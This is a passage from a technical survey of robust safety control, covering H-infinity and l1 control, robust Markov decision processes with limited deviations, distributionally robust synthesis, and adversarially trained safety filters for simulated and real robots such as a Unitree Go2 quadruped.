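The hardware trial used a Unitree Go2 quadruped and a Crazyflie, a small quadrotor. The Go2 had 30 seconds to visit four waypoints while the drone turned towards it at random moments. The filter controlled only the Go2 and was trained assuming that the drone would keep a constant speed and heading. LEAP-CBF did best on both safety and distance to the final waypoint, followed by the filter with a pointwise bound. In one comparison where the drone turned into the Go2's path, the Go2 collided with it under the filter without a disturbance model but avoided it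 under LEAP-CBF.

### Energy and H-infinity control

Limits on total disturbance are much older than this filter. H-infinity control, which engineers introduced in the early 1980s, measures the disturbance by its energy and limits how much the system can amplify it. The designer picks an output, the quantities that should stay small, and looks for a policy under which the output's energy is never more than γ² times the disturbance's. For the running example without its hard limits, the requirement might be

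sum of (x_k² + u_k²) ≤ γ² × sum of w_k², for every disturbance signal, starting from x_0 = 0.

The smallest possible γ² is 5, and the policy u = −2x achieves it. A push of w moves the state to w, and the correction is −2w, so the push adds w² + 4w² = 5w² to the left-hand side.

Moving everything to one side turns this into a game. The controller minimises, and the disturbance maximises,

sum of (x_k² + u_k²) − γ² × sum of w_k²,

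so the disturbance pays a price of γ² for each unit of energy. Karapetyan, Iannelli and Lygeros (2022), in *On the Regret of H∞ Control*, give the backward recursion for a finite horizon. In the running example, the value of the game is always mx², where m starts at 1 at the final step. Each step back in time replaces it by

1 + 4m/(1 + (1 − 1/γ²)m).

With several state variables, m becomes a matrix, and the computation still needs no grid. The penalty weight on the disturbance must exceed m at every step where the disturbance acts. Otherwise, increasing the disturbance raises the objective without limit, and the value is infinite. The lowest workable weight is 1 for a single step, 3.35 for two and 4.66 for three, and it approaches 5 as the horizon grows. It is lower for short horizons because some of the corrections come after the horizon ends.

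When the penalty on the disturbance is finite and high enough, the worst disturbance is proportional to the state, so it is largest when the state is far from zero. Real disturbances seldom follow this pattern. Karapetyan and colleagues compare the H-infinity controller with one that knows the whole disturbance in advance, and bound the extra control cost by a function of the distance between the actual signal and the worst one. The bound gives a rough measure of how much performance the H-infinity controller loses by guarding against the worst case.

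Lowering the penalty on the disturbance makes it stronger and the controller more conservative. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar, 2026), each of several controllers plans against an adversary that is penalized for departing from the other controllers' expected policies. When this penalty is very high, each controller assumes the others will follow those policies. Lowering it to zero gives H-infinity control if a separate penalty on the disturbance's magnitude remains. The drone trial similarly treated an unexpected turn as the disturbance, rather than the drone's motion as such.

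For systems without a simple model, reinforcement learning can search for both players' policies. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) uses this approach to control a quadrotor.

### Why a limited ratio does not keep a hard limit

A penalty on disturbance energy discourages large pushes but does not rule them out. When the state has hard limits, Mayne, Raković and colleagues (2004), in *Characterization of the solution to a constrained H∞ optimal control problem*, therefore add a pointwise bound on the disturbance to the game. Without one, they expect some disturbance sequence to break the limits under any policy. Their solution computes N-step safe sets by backward recursion and uses the energy game to choose among the controls that keep the state in those sets. The recursion ensures safety, while γ affects performance.

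Capping the energy instead of penalizing it does not solve the problem either. *Global Convergence of Direct Policy Search for State-Feedback H∞ Robust Control* (2022) points out that the optimal policy is the same whatever the cap. In a linear system, ten times the disturbance produces ten times the output, so the size of the cap cancels out. When the system must stay within a hard limit, the size of the cap matters.

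In the running example, the two aims can conflict. The table gives the largest disturbances that three policies can withstand from x = 0. For the policies that are never cut off, the disturbance must be small enough to keep their control at or below 4 units.

| Policy | Push at every step | Total push | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5x, never cut off | 1.33 | 2.67 | 5.33 |
| −2x, never cut off | 2 | 2 | 4 |
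| −2x, cut off at ±4 | 2 | 4 | 12 |

By the H-infinity criterion, −2x is better than −1.5x because its worst energy ratio is 5, compared with 13 for −1.5x. But −1.5x can withstand more disturbance energy before the motor reaches its limit. The rankings differ because the ratio adds up the output over all steps, whereas a hard limit depends only on the peak. Engineers measure the peak with the energy-to-peak gain, which *Robust Shape Control of Gyroscopic Tensegrity Robotic Arm* (2020) uses to bound the largest error of a robot arm.

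Allowing the motor to run at full power raises the energy limit to 12. The worst signal is then 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on, which takes the state to 3, 3.5 and 3.75, towards the point of no return at 4. A single push of 4 would have needed an energy of 16. Spreading the disturbance over several steps takes less energy, even though the total push is larger, at 6.

An energy ratio can still lead to a hard guarantee if the designer also assumes a budget. Li, Kolmanovsky and Chen (2024), in *Data-Driven Predictive Control with Adaptive Disturbance Attenuation for Constrained Systems*, use a quadratic function V of the state that satisfies

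V(next state) ≤ V(current state) − |output|² + γ²|w|².

Adding up these inequalities shows that V never exceeds its starting value plus γ² times the total disturbance energy. The state therefore stays inside an ellipsoid, which the design must fit inside the limits. The controller repeats this design during operation, using the measured state and a forecast of the disturbance energy. When the forecast energy is high, the controller can use a larger γ to keep the state and control within their limits.

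Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Backward Reachability using Integral Quadratic Constraints for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, apply a similar idea to nonlinear systems over a finite horizon. They look for a polynomial V(t, x) that rises no faster than the disturbance's energy accumulates. If V starts at or below some level c and the total energy is below R², V never exceeds c + R². They choose V so that every state satisfying this bound at the final time lies in the target set. To find V and the control policy, they alternate between the two, holding one fixed while searching for the other. One of their examples is a quadrotor model with six state variables and imperfect motors.

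Up to a change of sign, J satisfies this inequality under the fallback with quadratic effort. Any function that satisfies it and does not exceed zero in the failure set is a lower bound on J. Finding such a function is harder than training an adversary, but any error underestimates J, which is the safe direction.

### Peaks instead of energy

l1 control suits pointwise bounds better. It minimises the peak-to-peak gain, the largest possible ratio of the output's peak to the disturbance's peak. For a linear system, this gain is the sum of the magnitudes of the response to a single unit push. With u = −1.5x, the sums found earlier for the tube were 2 for the state and 3 for the control. With u = −2x they are 1 and 2, so 4 units of control are enough for pushes of up to 2 at every step. No policy can do better in this example.

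The worst signal for a peak-to-peak gain is at full strength at every step, with the signs chosen so that the effects add up. A tight limit on total disturbance excludes such a signal. Anderson, Doyle and colleagues (2019), in *System Level Synthesis*, show that over a finite horizon the l1 problem is a linear program, while the H-infinity problem is a semidefinite program, which generally takes longer to solve. In both cases, limits on the state and control can be added as constraints that must hold for every disturbance in a given set.

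Peak-to-peak gains are also easier to limit than energy gains while a controller is learning. Lai and Seiler (2025), in *Safety Filter for Robust Disturbance Rejection via Online Optimization*, study a controller that learns to cancel a disturbance by weighting its recent estimated values. With a perfect model, the controller reduced the standard deviation of the output from 0.27 to 0.06, but a small model error made the system unstable. Their filter limits the sum of the magnitudes of the weights at each step, which is enough to limit the peak-to-peak gain of the learning part. The energy gain has no such step-by-step test. Lai and Seiler use "safety" to mean that the output stays bounded despite the model error, and their filter does not keep the state out of a given failure set.

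## A decision process with perturbed transition probabilities

The bounds and budgets above limit the size of a disturbance, such as a push on a robot. Sometimes the designer is uncertain about a probability instead. For example, a designer may estimate that a pump fails on one day in a hundred, but the estimate may be wrong, or the failure rate may rise during a heatwave. Researchers in operations research and reinforcement learning study such problems as Markov decision processes.

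### Choosing the odds instead of the outcome

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), an introduction to the field, starts from the standard definition. A Markov decision process has finite sets of states and actions. In state s, action a leads to state s' with a probability that depends only on s, a and s', not on earlier states or actions. Each transition gives a reward, and the aim is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward.

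The process also fits the equation x_(k+1) = f(x_k, u_k, w_k). Let w_k be a random number between 0 and 1, and let f divide that interval into one piece for each possible next state, with length equal to that state's probability. If the system fails with probability 0.01 at every step, f sends it to the failure set whenever w_k is below 0.01.

An adversary that chooses w_k directly would choose 0, and the system would fail at the first step. No policy would then be safe in a process where every action carries some risk, however small. In a robust Markov decision process, the adversary chooses only the transition probabilities, from a given set, and the next state is drawn at random according to them. It might raise the failure probability from 0.01 to 0.05, but it can't make the system fail at a particular step.

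*A Dynamic Game Approach to Distributionally Robust Safety Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Yang, 2017) places this approach between two older ones. One uses only the range of the disturbance, so it assumes the worst value in that range and ignores any data on how often that value occurs. The other relies on a single estimated distribution, which uses all the data but may produce an unsafe controller if the estimate is wrong.

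### The recursion for the probability of staying safe

The safety claim now includes a probability: there is a policy that avoids failure for N steps with probability at least α, whichever allowed transition probabilities the adversary chooses. Let V_k(s) be the highest probability that a policy can guarantee from state s with k steps to go. V_0 is 1 outside the failure set and 0 inside it. For states outside the failure set,

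V_(k+1)(s) = max over a of min over p of the sum of p(s')V_k(s') over all s',

where p may be any distribution that the adversary is allowed in state s after action a. Inside the failure set, V_(k+1) is 0.

Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, developed this kind of recursion for expected rewards in 2005. Safety is the case where the only reward is a 1 for reaching the end of the horizon without failure. Yang extended the safety version to continuous states.

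If the adversary has only one distribution to choose from, the recursion gives the ordinary probability of staying safe. If the adversary can choose any distribution over the possible next states, it puts all the probability on the worst state. V_k is then always 0 or 1, and the states where it is 1 form the k-step safe set from the earlier sections.

### What rectangularity assumes

The recursion minimises separately at each state-action pair, which is correct only if the adversary's choice at one pair doesn't restrict its choice at another. Researchers call this assumption rectangularity, because the possible values of two numbers that vary independently between limits fill a rectangle.

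Suppose a car takes two bends, and a crosswind makes exactly one of them dangerous. The probability of a crash is 0.05 at that bend and 0.01 at the other, so the total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99, or 5.95 per cent. A rectangular set that allows both values at each bend also allows 0.05 at both, so the recursion gives a total risk of 9.75 per cent.

The error is conservative, but it can grow with the number of states. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, compare a ball of possible models with the smallest rectangular set around it. The fraction of that set's volume that the ball fills falls exponentially with the number of states. In ten dimensions, a ball fills 0.25 per cent of the cube around it. The difference in harm is smaller than the difference in volume, though. If the model errors are small enough for their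 effects to add up, the worst corner of an n-dimensional cube is at most √n times as harmful as the worst point of the ball, or about 3.2 times for n = 10.

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard for general convex sets, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clement, 2018) cites a 2013 proof of NP-hardness by Wolfram Wiesemann and colleagues.

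Grand-Clément gives a short proof that finding the worst case is NP-hard even with one unknown distribution and no decisions. The proof uses a network in which lines join some pairs of points. At each step, the system jumps to a point drawn from a distribution p that does not depend on its current point. The reward is 1 unless a line joins the old point to the new one. The adversary chooses p once, to make the expected reward as small as possible. It does best by spreading p evenly over the largest group of points that are all joined to one another. If that group has m points, the only rewards come from drawing the same point twice in a row, which has probability 1/m. Finding the worst case therefore also gives m, and finding m is a well-known NP-hard problem. Grand-Clément credits ChatGPT with finding the proof.

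Some sets that link different states are still tractable. Goyal and Grand-Clément build every transition distribution as a fixed mixture of a few underlying distributions, called factors, and let the adversary choose each factor separately. In their experiments, the resulting policy did better than one computed for a rectangular set. But Grand-Clément's later introduction shows that when rewards don't depend on the next state, the worst case over a factor set is the same as over the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Linking states therefore doesn't help by itself, and any advantage must come from the factor model allowing a smaller range of probabilities. Kumar and colleagues argue that the hardness proof also doesn't apply to balls like the one in their comparison, and propose algorithms for them.

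### A limited number of deviations

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, let the adversary choose the transition probabilities separately at each step, but allow it to deviate from their nominal values at most D times over the horizon.

Suppose a process has 20 steps, each with a failure probability of 0.01, or 0.05 if the adversary deviates at that step. With D deviations, the total risk of failure is 1 − 0.99^(20−D) × 0.95^D. This is 18 per cent with no deviations, 25 per cent with two and 64 per cent with twenty. A rectangular set allows a deviation at every step, so its worst-case risk is 64 per cent.

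As with any disturbance budget, the state has to include what is left of it, here the number of remaining deviations, d. For safety, the recursion becomes

V_(k+1)(s, d) = max over a of the smaller of
(i) the sum of p_0(s')V_k(s', d), and
(ii) the minimum over p of the sum of p(s')V_k(s', d − 1),

where p_0 is the nominal distribution. In (i) the adversary saves its deviation, and in (ii) it spends one. When d is 0, only (i) remains. The table of values is D + 1 times as large as before, and the computing time grows in proportion to D.

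The number of deviations allowed can change what the controller should do. Suppose the example also has a cautious action, which fails with probability 0.02 whether or not the adversary deviates. A designer who allows a deviation at every step compares 0.02 with 0.05 and always chooses the cautious action. With a limit on deviations, caution adds 0.01 to the risk of failure at every step but removes only about 0.04 in total for each deviation left. It is therefore worthwhile only for the last eight steps if two deviations remain, only for the last four if one remains, and not at all if none remain.

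| Deviations allowed | Risk with the ordinary action only | Lowest worst-case risk with both actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| 5 | 33.5% | 33.2% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 33.2% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 33.2% |

To help choose D, Mannor and colleagues bound the number of deviations when each step deviates independently with a known probability. If that probability is 0.05, their formula gives a limit of four deviations in 20 steps with 95 per cent confidence. An exact calculation lowers the limit to three, and the worst-case risk is then 28 per cent. The average risk under random deviations is 21 per cent, because they don't always reach that limit.

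Independence is a strong assumption. A storm that lasts ten steps uses ten deviations, so a designer who expects one such storm needs D = 10. Mannor and colleagues also describe a version in which a small deviation uses only a fraction of the allowance, which makes it similar to the effort budgets of the previous section.

In another version, the adversary chooses D states in advance and permanently changes their transition probabilities, and the controller never learns which states they are. Suppose the system can move from s_0 to either s_1 or s_2, and D = 1. This adversary must decide beforehand which state to make worse, while the adversary in the recursion can wait to see which one the system reaches. The adversary that chooses in advance has less freedom, but planning against it is NP-hard, even if each state's probabilities can vary only along a line segment. The problem is tractable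 if only the rewards are uncertain.

### A shop with occasional rushes

Mannor and colleagues tested their method on stock control. A shop can hold up to 20 items, and it buys each for 5 and sells it for 50. Holding n items costs 2n² a day, and turning away n customers costs 7n². On an ordinary day, the number of customers follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10. A deviation is a day when 20 customers arrive.

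They simulated 100,000 runs of 100 days, with three different rush probabilities. When D was close to the expected number of rushes, the policy earned about as much as one that knew the rush probability. The policies for D = 0 and D = 100 earned less.

The reason is that, at these prices, restocking to 10 items every morning earns an average of about 156 on an ordinary day and loses 450 in a rush. Restocking to 15 items, the fixed level with the best worst case, loses about 7 on an ordinary day and earns 50 in a rush. If one day in ten brings a rush, ignoring rushes and restocking to 10 earns an average of 95 a day, while preparing for a rush every day by restocking to 15 loses about 1. The best fixed level at that rate is 11 items, which earns 101.

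### Deviations that the controller cannot see

The recursion assumes that the controller has access to the number of remaining deviations. Grand-Clément raises the objection that a controller normally observes only the states, and it is not obvious how to determine which distribution produced the latest state. He answers that a deviation can be identified if the new state was impossible under the nominal probabilities.

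This condition never holds in the 20-step example. The system survives a step with probability 0.99 if the adversary doesn't deviate and 0.95 if it does, so survival is almost no evidence of whether it deviated. A controller that follows the policy for D = 2 but never notices a deviation will still use the cautious action for the last eight steps. If the adversary has deviated twice by then, the total risk is 31 per cent instead of 25. Always using the ordinary action would have kept the risk at 25 per cent without counting deviations.

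Mannor and colleagues anticipated the objection in 2012. They argue that in some applications a separate signal reveals the deviation, such as a storm on a helicopter's route or a market crash for an investor. In others, the nominal and perturbed distributions barely overlap. The shop is an example of the second case, since 20 or more customers arrive on only about one ordinary day in 290. The controller can count every such day as a rush, and the designer can allow one or two extra deviations for false alarms. About 29 per cent of 100-day runs would contain at least one false alarm, but fewer than 1 per cent would contain more than two.

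The same difficulty affects k-rectangularity, a later generalisation in which the controller tracks which probabilities the adversary can still choose. For any group of states not yet visited, the adversary's past choices may leave at most k different sets of options. A limit of D deviations corresponds to k = D + 1. Grand-Clément calls the need to observe past probabilities an important limitation and adds that some sets require a very large k.

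### When the Bellman equation is exact

The recursion can also be too pessimistic if the controller can learn how the adversary behaves. In *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2025) study this for an infinite horizon, where a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as one now. The recursion then becomes the robust Bellman equation, with the same function V on both sides. They ask when the equation's solution equals the best value a controller can guarantee.

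The controller's choices may depend on the whole history, on the current state and time, or on the current state alone. The adversary has the same three options, which gives nine information patterns. It also matters whether the adversary sees the controller's action before choosing. In an inventory problem, an adversary that sees the order can make demand low after a large order and high after a small one. Wang and colleagues consider it more natural in this problem for the adversary to choose the demand distribution without seeing the order.

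| When the adversary chooses | Its set of choices | Controller | Patterns for which the equation is exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| After seeing the action | Any | Deterministic or randomised | All nine |
| Before seeing the action | Convex | Randomised | All nine |
| Before seeing the action | Non-convex | Randomised | Seven |
| Before seeing the action | Convex or not | Deterministic | Six |

The equation is exact whenever the adversary can use at least as much information as the controller, as in the six patterns in the last row. In the seventh pattern in the row above, the controller uses the whole history and the adversary uses the current state and time. In every pattern where the equation can fail, the controller has more information than the adversary and can use it to learn.

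One of their counterexamples has a starting state with two actions. One action leads to a good state, which gives a reward of 1, and the other to a bad state, which gives a reward of −1. Both states lead back to the start. The adversary chooses which action leads to the good state, but has to make the same choice every time. According to the Bellman equation, the controller can do no better than toss a coin at every visit, which gives a value of 0. But a controller that remembers the result of its first toss can repeat the action if it was good and switch if it was bad. From the second visit on, it always gets a reward of 1. The value of this policy is γ³/(1 − γ²), or about 3.8 for γ = 0.9.

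Wang and colleagues prove that the equation's solution never exceeds the best value the controller can guarantee, so a certificate based on that solution remains valid in these cases. Learning may also help less in safety problems, because the first bad outcome can be the failure itself, and a controller would have to learn from near misses.

### A safety controller for an uncertain distribution

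Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications*, apply the recursion to systems with continuous states. They start from a few recorded disturbances and let the adversary use any distribution within a Wasserstein distance θ of the recorded distribution. In its simplest form, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. With five samples, moving one by 0.1 produces a distribution at a distance of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 from the original. If that move turns a safe step into a failure, a radius of θ = 0.02 lowers the guaranteed probability of surviving the step from 1 to 0.8.

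The adversary has infinitely many distributions to choose from, but a duality theorem reduces its problem to finding a single price λ. With p_i as the weight of the recorded disturbance v_i, the worst-case expected value of V after control u is

max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λθ + the sum over i of p_i × min over w of [V(f(x, u, w)) + λ|w − v_i|] }.

Each sample moves to wherever it does the most harm after subtracting a penalty of λ per unit of distance, much as H-infinity control penalizes the disturbance by γ² per unit of energy. When θ is zero, λ is so large that no sample moves and the controller uses the data as given, but when θ is very large, λ is zero and the adversary in effect chooses the outcome again.

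For polynomial systems, Chen and colleagues avoid computing on a grid by looking for a barrier function that is at most 1 in the safe set and at most 0 outside it. Under the worst allowed distribution, its expected value may fall by only a small amount at each step. If the function starts at 0.96 and its expected value falls by at most 0.0015 per step, the probability of staying safe for 40 steps is at least 0.96 − 40 × 0.0015 = 0.90.

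They used these figures for the system

x_(k+1) = x_k + 0.1x_k² + u_k + w_k,

where x has to stay at or above −2 for 40 steps from a start between −0.5 and 0. The control lies between 0 and 2, and the disturbance between −4 and 1. A pointwise bound is useless here, because disturbances of −4 take the state below the limit within two steps, even with full control. Using five samples, Chen and colleagues computed one controller for a radius of 0.1 and another for 0.01. In 10,000 simulated runs, the first kept the system safe 99.3 per cent of the time and the second 91.8 per cent. In a system with four state variables and a horizon of 100 steps, the certificate required 92 per cent and the controller achieved 98.13 per cent.

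However, the guarantee didn't apply in the first of these tests. It assumes that the true distribution lies within the chosen radius, but that distribution was a truncated bell curve over the range from −4 to 1, and no set of five points can come within 0.1 of it. The high success rates are evidence that the controllers work well in simulation, but they don't test the guarantee.

A room-heating test compared the method with a controller that made no allowance for error in its samples. Each controller had to achieve at least a 90 per cent probability of warming the room from about 23.7 to about 24.5 degrees within 12 steps while keeping it between 23 and 26. To save energy, both left the heater off whenever their calculations allowed it. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times for each number of samples, using radii they chose themselves, and counted how often the resulting policy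 met the requirement under the true distribution.

| Samples | Radius θ | Robust controller | Controller that trusts its samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 99% | 54% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 100% | 66% |
| 10 | 0.025 | 99% | 68% |
| 20 | 0.01 | 100% | 74% |
| 40 | 0.005 | 100% | 86% |

The adversary in this method may choose a new distribution at every step. If the real distribution is unknown but constant, the controller is more cautious than it needs to be, as in the earlier example of a spring with unknown stiffness. Chen and colleagues leave this case for future work because the backward recursion no longer applies directly. Rectangularity requires the adversary to choose separately in each state, which it could not do if a single distribution acted in all of them.

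## A simulated walking robot trained against an adversary

The recursions for safe sets and survival probabilities require a formula for the next state or a table of transition probabilities. Both are hard to obtain in a usable form for a walking robot, because its feet touch and leave the ground several times a second and the equations of motion change each time. However, a physics simulator can compute the next state from a state, a control and a disturbance, and reinforcement learning can train a controller using only simulated runs. To make the controller robust, researchers train a second policy, the adversary, which chooses the disturbances and earns a reward when the controller does badly.

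### A policy that learns where to push

Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya proposed a method of this kind in 2005, based on H-infinity control. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to deep neural networks. They wanted controllers trained in a simulator to work on real robots, and reasoned that an error in the simulator acts like an extra force. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the difference acts like a force on the feet against the direction of motion. A controller that withstands well-chosen forces should therefore cope with wrong values for friction and mass.

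Training alternates between the two policies, freezing one while the other learns. The controller first learns to increase the expected total reward, then the adversary learns to reduce it. The designer decides where the adversary may push and how hard, which amounts to a pointwise bound. For a simulated one-legged hopper, the adversary could apply a force to the foot. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make the learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can always prevent the controller from doing its task.

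Some of the learned attacks were subtle. When a cart was moving fast with its pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up more to stay under it. Pushing the other way would have been less effective because the cart could have slowed down.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 controllers for each of five simulated tasks, starting from different random settings. Adversarial training generally gave higher rewards than ordinary training when they changed the robot's mass or the friction, and when they trained a new adversary against the finished controller. They also report better performance without any disturbance. The average controller did better in four tasks, but the gap between the best controllers was smaller. With adversarial training, the best controller scored higher on the two-legged walker (5,854 against 5,418) and the half-cheetah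 (5,444 against 5,093), and slightly lower on the hopper and the swimmer.

Later tests were less favourable to adversarial training. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) compared several methods on a cart with a pole. Adversarial training did best when random noise affected the motor, but PPO, a standard algorithm, did better under sudden, lasting pushes. Random noise on the pole made little difference to the ranking. This was only one simple system, but it shows that training against an adversary doesn't automatically help with other disturbances.

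*Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes another problem. The adversary may learn faster than the controller, and then its disturbances become too aggressive and training becomes unstable. Some later methods add limits on energy gain, borrowed from H-infinity control, but these require extra tuning. Others let the adversary alter only the controller's actions, which is less suitable for a persistent external force.

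### Total reward and the worst moment

A controller with a high expected total reward can still be unsafe. Suppose the reward at each step is the margin to failure. A run with margins of 5, 5, 5 and −1 has a total of 14 but includes a failure, while a run with margins of 2, 2, 2 and 2 has a total of 8 and is safe throughout. The safety value function ranks them correctly because it uses the smallest margin, which is −1 in the first run and 2 in the second. The choice of objective also affects what the adversary learns. If it is rewarded for lowering the total, slowing the robot down may increase its reward as much as knocking it over.

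Limiting the expected cost of failures doesn't solve this. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* that such a limit averages the danger at one state over the whole trajectory. Averages can also mislead in evaluation. Glossop's score divided the return by the length of the run, and in some tests a controller that dropped the pole quickly scored higher because its run had fewer steps.

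To train for the worst moment, researchers replace the sum of rewards with a discounted, discrete-time version of the Isaacs equation:

V(x) = (1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ min{ ℓ(x), max_u min_w V(f(x, u, w)) }.

Here ℓ(x) is the current margin to failure and γ is slightly below 1. The discount makes repeated updates converge to a single solution, which approaches the true safety value as γ approaches 1. Li, Hu and colleagues prove that, for systems with finitely many states, a controller improves steadily towards the best one if each round evaluates the controller against its worst disturbance and then updates it.

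For any γ below 1, however, the discount makes states look safer than they are. Suppose a crash is certain t steps ahead. The margin is 1 at every step before the crash and −1 at the crash, where the run ends. The discounted value is then 1 − 2γ^t. With γ = 0.99, this is positive for t = 69 or more, so the equation classifies a state as safe even when a crash is certain 69 steps later.

### ISAACS and gameplay filters

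*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) combines this equation with adversarial training. A critic network estimates the value, while a control policy is trained to raise it and a disturbance policy is trained to lower it. The disturbance policy is updated several times for each update of the control policy, so that it can adapt to the current controller.

Training against only the latest adversary can make the policies cycle. For example, a car may learn to pass an obstacle on the left, switch to the right when the adversary learns to attack that route, and switch back when the adversary adapts again. ISAACS therefore keeps a ranking of the best past policies for both the controller and the adversary, and draws the adversary for each run from it.

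*MAGICS* (2024) proves that a related training method converges locally, meaning if it starts close enough to a suitable equilibrium. At such an equilibrium, small changes to the disturbance policy don't make it more harmful, but a very different policy might still do more damage.

The ISAACS experiments used a simulated model car that had to stay on a straight road and avoid obstacles. The car had five state variables, few enough to compute a solution on a grid of 91 million cells. The learned value had a false-safe rate of 1.4 per cent and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4 per cent, although its network had less than a thousandth as many parameters as the grid had cells.

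Hsu and colleagues then tested several safety filters against the worst-case disturbance from the grid. They used 395 starting states from which the learned fallback policy could stay safe but the task controller would fail.

| What the filter checks | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|
| Whether the learned value is positive | 94% |
| A simulated run against the learned adversary | 99% |
| A tube meant to cover every allowed disturbance for 50 steps | 100% |

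The first filter also reached 100 per cent when it required a value of at least 0.05 instead of zero. But this threshold needed manual tuning, which is hard to do before deployment.

*Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) builds on the filter in the second row. A gameplay filter works like model predictive shielding, except that it simulates the fallback policy against the learned adversary. It works with any simulator that runs faster than real time, so it can be used on robots too complex for a tube calculation.

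### Filtering a quadruped's controls

Oh and colleagues (2026) apply adversarial training to a simulated Unitree Go2 quadruped with 36 state variables. The control consists of 12 changes in joint position. The disturbance is a force of up to 50 newtons, about a third of the robot's weight, which can act at any point on the torso in any direction. It can stay at full strength throughout, whereas the adversary in LEAP-CBF has to keep its total effort low. A run fails if any monitored corner of the torso comes within 10 centimetres of the ground.

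A barrier filter normally needs the equations of motion to work out how a proposed control would change the margin. Oh and colleagues avoid this by learning a value that depends on the state, the control and the disturbance:

Q(x, u, w) = min{ ℓ(x), V(f(x, u, w)) }.

This is the smallest margin along the trajectory if the controller applies u now, the disturbance is w, and both sides play optimally afterwards. The filter applies the control closest to the proposed one that satisfies

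min_w Q(x, u, w) ≥ β(V(x)),

where β sets how much of the margin must remain after one step, as in the earlier barrier filters. Once a network has learned Q, the filter can check this condition without a formula for f.

Oh and colleagues first train the critic, the control policy and the disturbance policy together. The disturbance policy sees the chosen control as well as the state, and learns faster. This produces an adversary suited to the trained control policy, but the filter also has to assess controls that this policy would never choose. They therefore train a second disturbance policy on states and controls from many control policies saved from several training runs. In operation, this second disturbance policy supplies the disturbance for each candidate control, so the filter doesn't have to search for the worst w.

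They tested the filter in 50 runs with a simple task controller that steers the robot towards the right of the map. In all runs, the disturbance came from the policy trained against many controllers.

| Controller | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|
| Task controller alone | 16% |
| With a switching filter | 38% |
| With the learned barrier filter | 100% |

The switching filter also alternated between the task controller and the fallback policy so frequently that the robot often made little progress. With the barrier filter, the robot walked steadily, and the corrections to its controls were much smaller.

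With an exact value function, the switching filter would have prevented every failure that started inside the safe set. Oh and colleagues attribute its poor result to errors in the learned networks, compounded by its last-moment interventions. The running example, x_(k+1) = 2x_k + u_k + w_k with b = 1, shows how this can happen. The true safe interval is |x| ≤ 3, but suppose the learned one is |x| ≤ 3.2. At x = 2, a switching filter would accept u = −1.8, and a disturbance of +1 would then take the state to 3.2, outside the true interval. A barrier filter that allows the learned margin to halve at each step would limit the next three states to 2.6, 2.9 and 3.05, so the state could still leave the true interval, but not until the third step.

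Oh and colleagues report no ablations (tests that remove one part of the method at a time) for the quadruped. The barrier filter differs from the switching filter both in how it intervenes and in its use of the extra disturbance policy, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed. They also do not report how the success rate changes with the size of the force.

*Winning a Won Game* (2026) applies a related filter to a real Go2, which has to jump across a 25-centimetre gap. Simulations of the task include learned pushes of up to 30 newtons. A filter designed only to get the robot safely across often did so, but left it in danger of falling as it landed. The new filter also requires the robot to remain safe after landing, and had a significantly higher success rate than both filters it was compared with.

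### Disturbances that the adversary misses

The 50 successful runs are good evidence that the filter works against this adversary, but they don't prove that it works against every allowed force. As in LEAP-CBF, a learned adversary may miss the worst attack, so for a fixed controller, any error in the estimated worst-case margin is an overestimate.

A learned adversary can be much weaker than the worst-case disturbance. In the running example, suppose the controller is u = −1.2x, cut off at ±4, and the state starts at zero. An adversary that has learned to alternate between +1 and −1 never pushes the state more than 1 from zero, leaving a margin of at least 9 to the limit of 10. But as shown earlier, a constant disturbance of +1 drives the state out of the limits at the tenth step.

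A poor fallback policy only makes the gameplay filter more restrictive, but a poor adversary makes it accept unsafe controls. Hsu and colleagues used the grid solution to measure this second error in the car experiment. Of the states where the learned controller failed in the true worst case, simulation against the learned adversary classified 12 per cent as safe.

Another weakness of the quadruped test is that the filter predicted the disturbance using the same policy that attacked the robot. The test therefore shows how the filter performs when it has a very good model of its opponent. Oh and colleagues used a harder test on a pendulum with two state variables, where they could compute the worst disturbance separately for each finished filter. All 20 trajectories stayed safe, even though they started near the edge of the learned safe set.

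This calculation is infeasible with 36 variables, but researchers could train a new adversary against the finished filter, much as Pinto and colleagues did with their controllers. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) repeats such training from 10 random seeds to find the worst case for each controller. If one attempt had a 20 per cent chance of finding the worst attack, ten independent attempts would have an 89 per cent chance of finding it at least once. More attempts can bring the estimated margin closer to the true one, but the estimate can still be too high.

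Training against more adversaries doesn't guarantee robustness either. The same paper describes a method that trains a controller against a group of adversaries and updates only the most harmful ones. In a variant that updated the whole group, the controller performed badly even against the worst adversary it had trained against.

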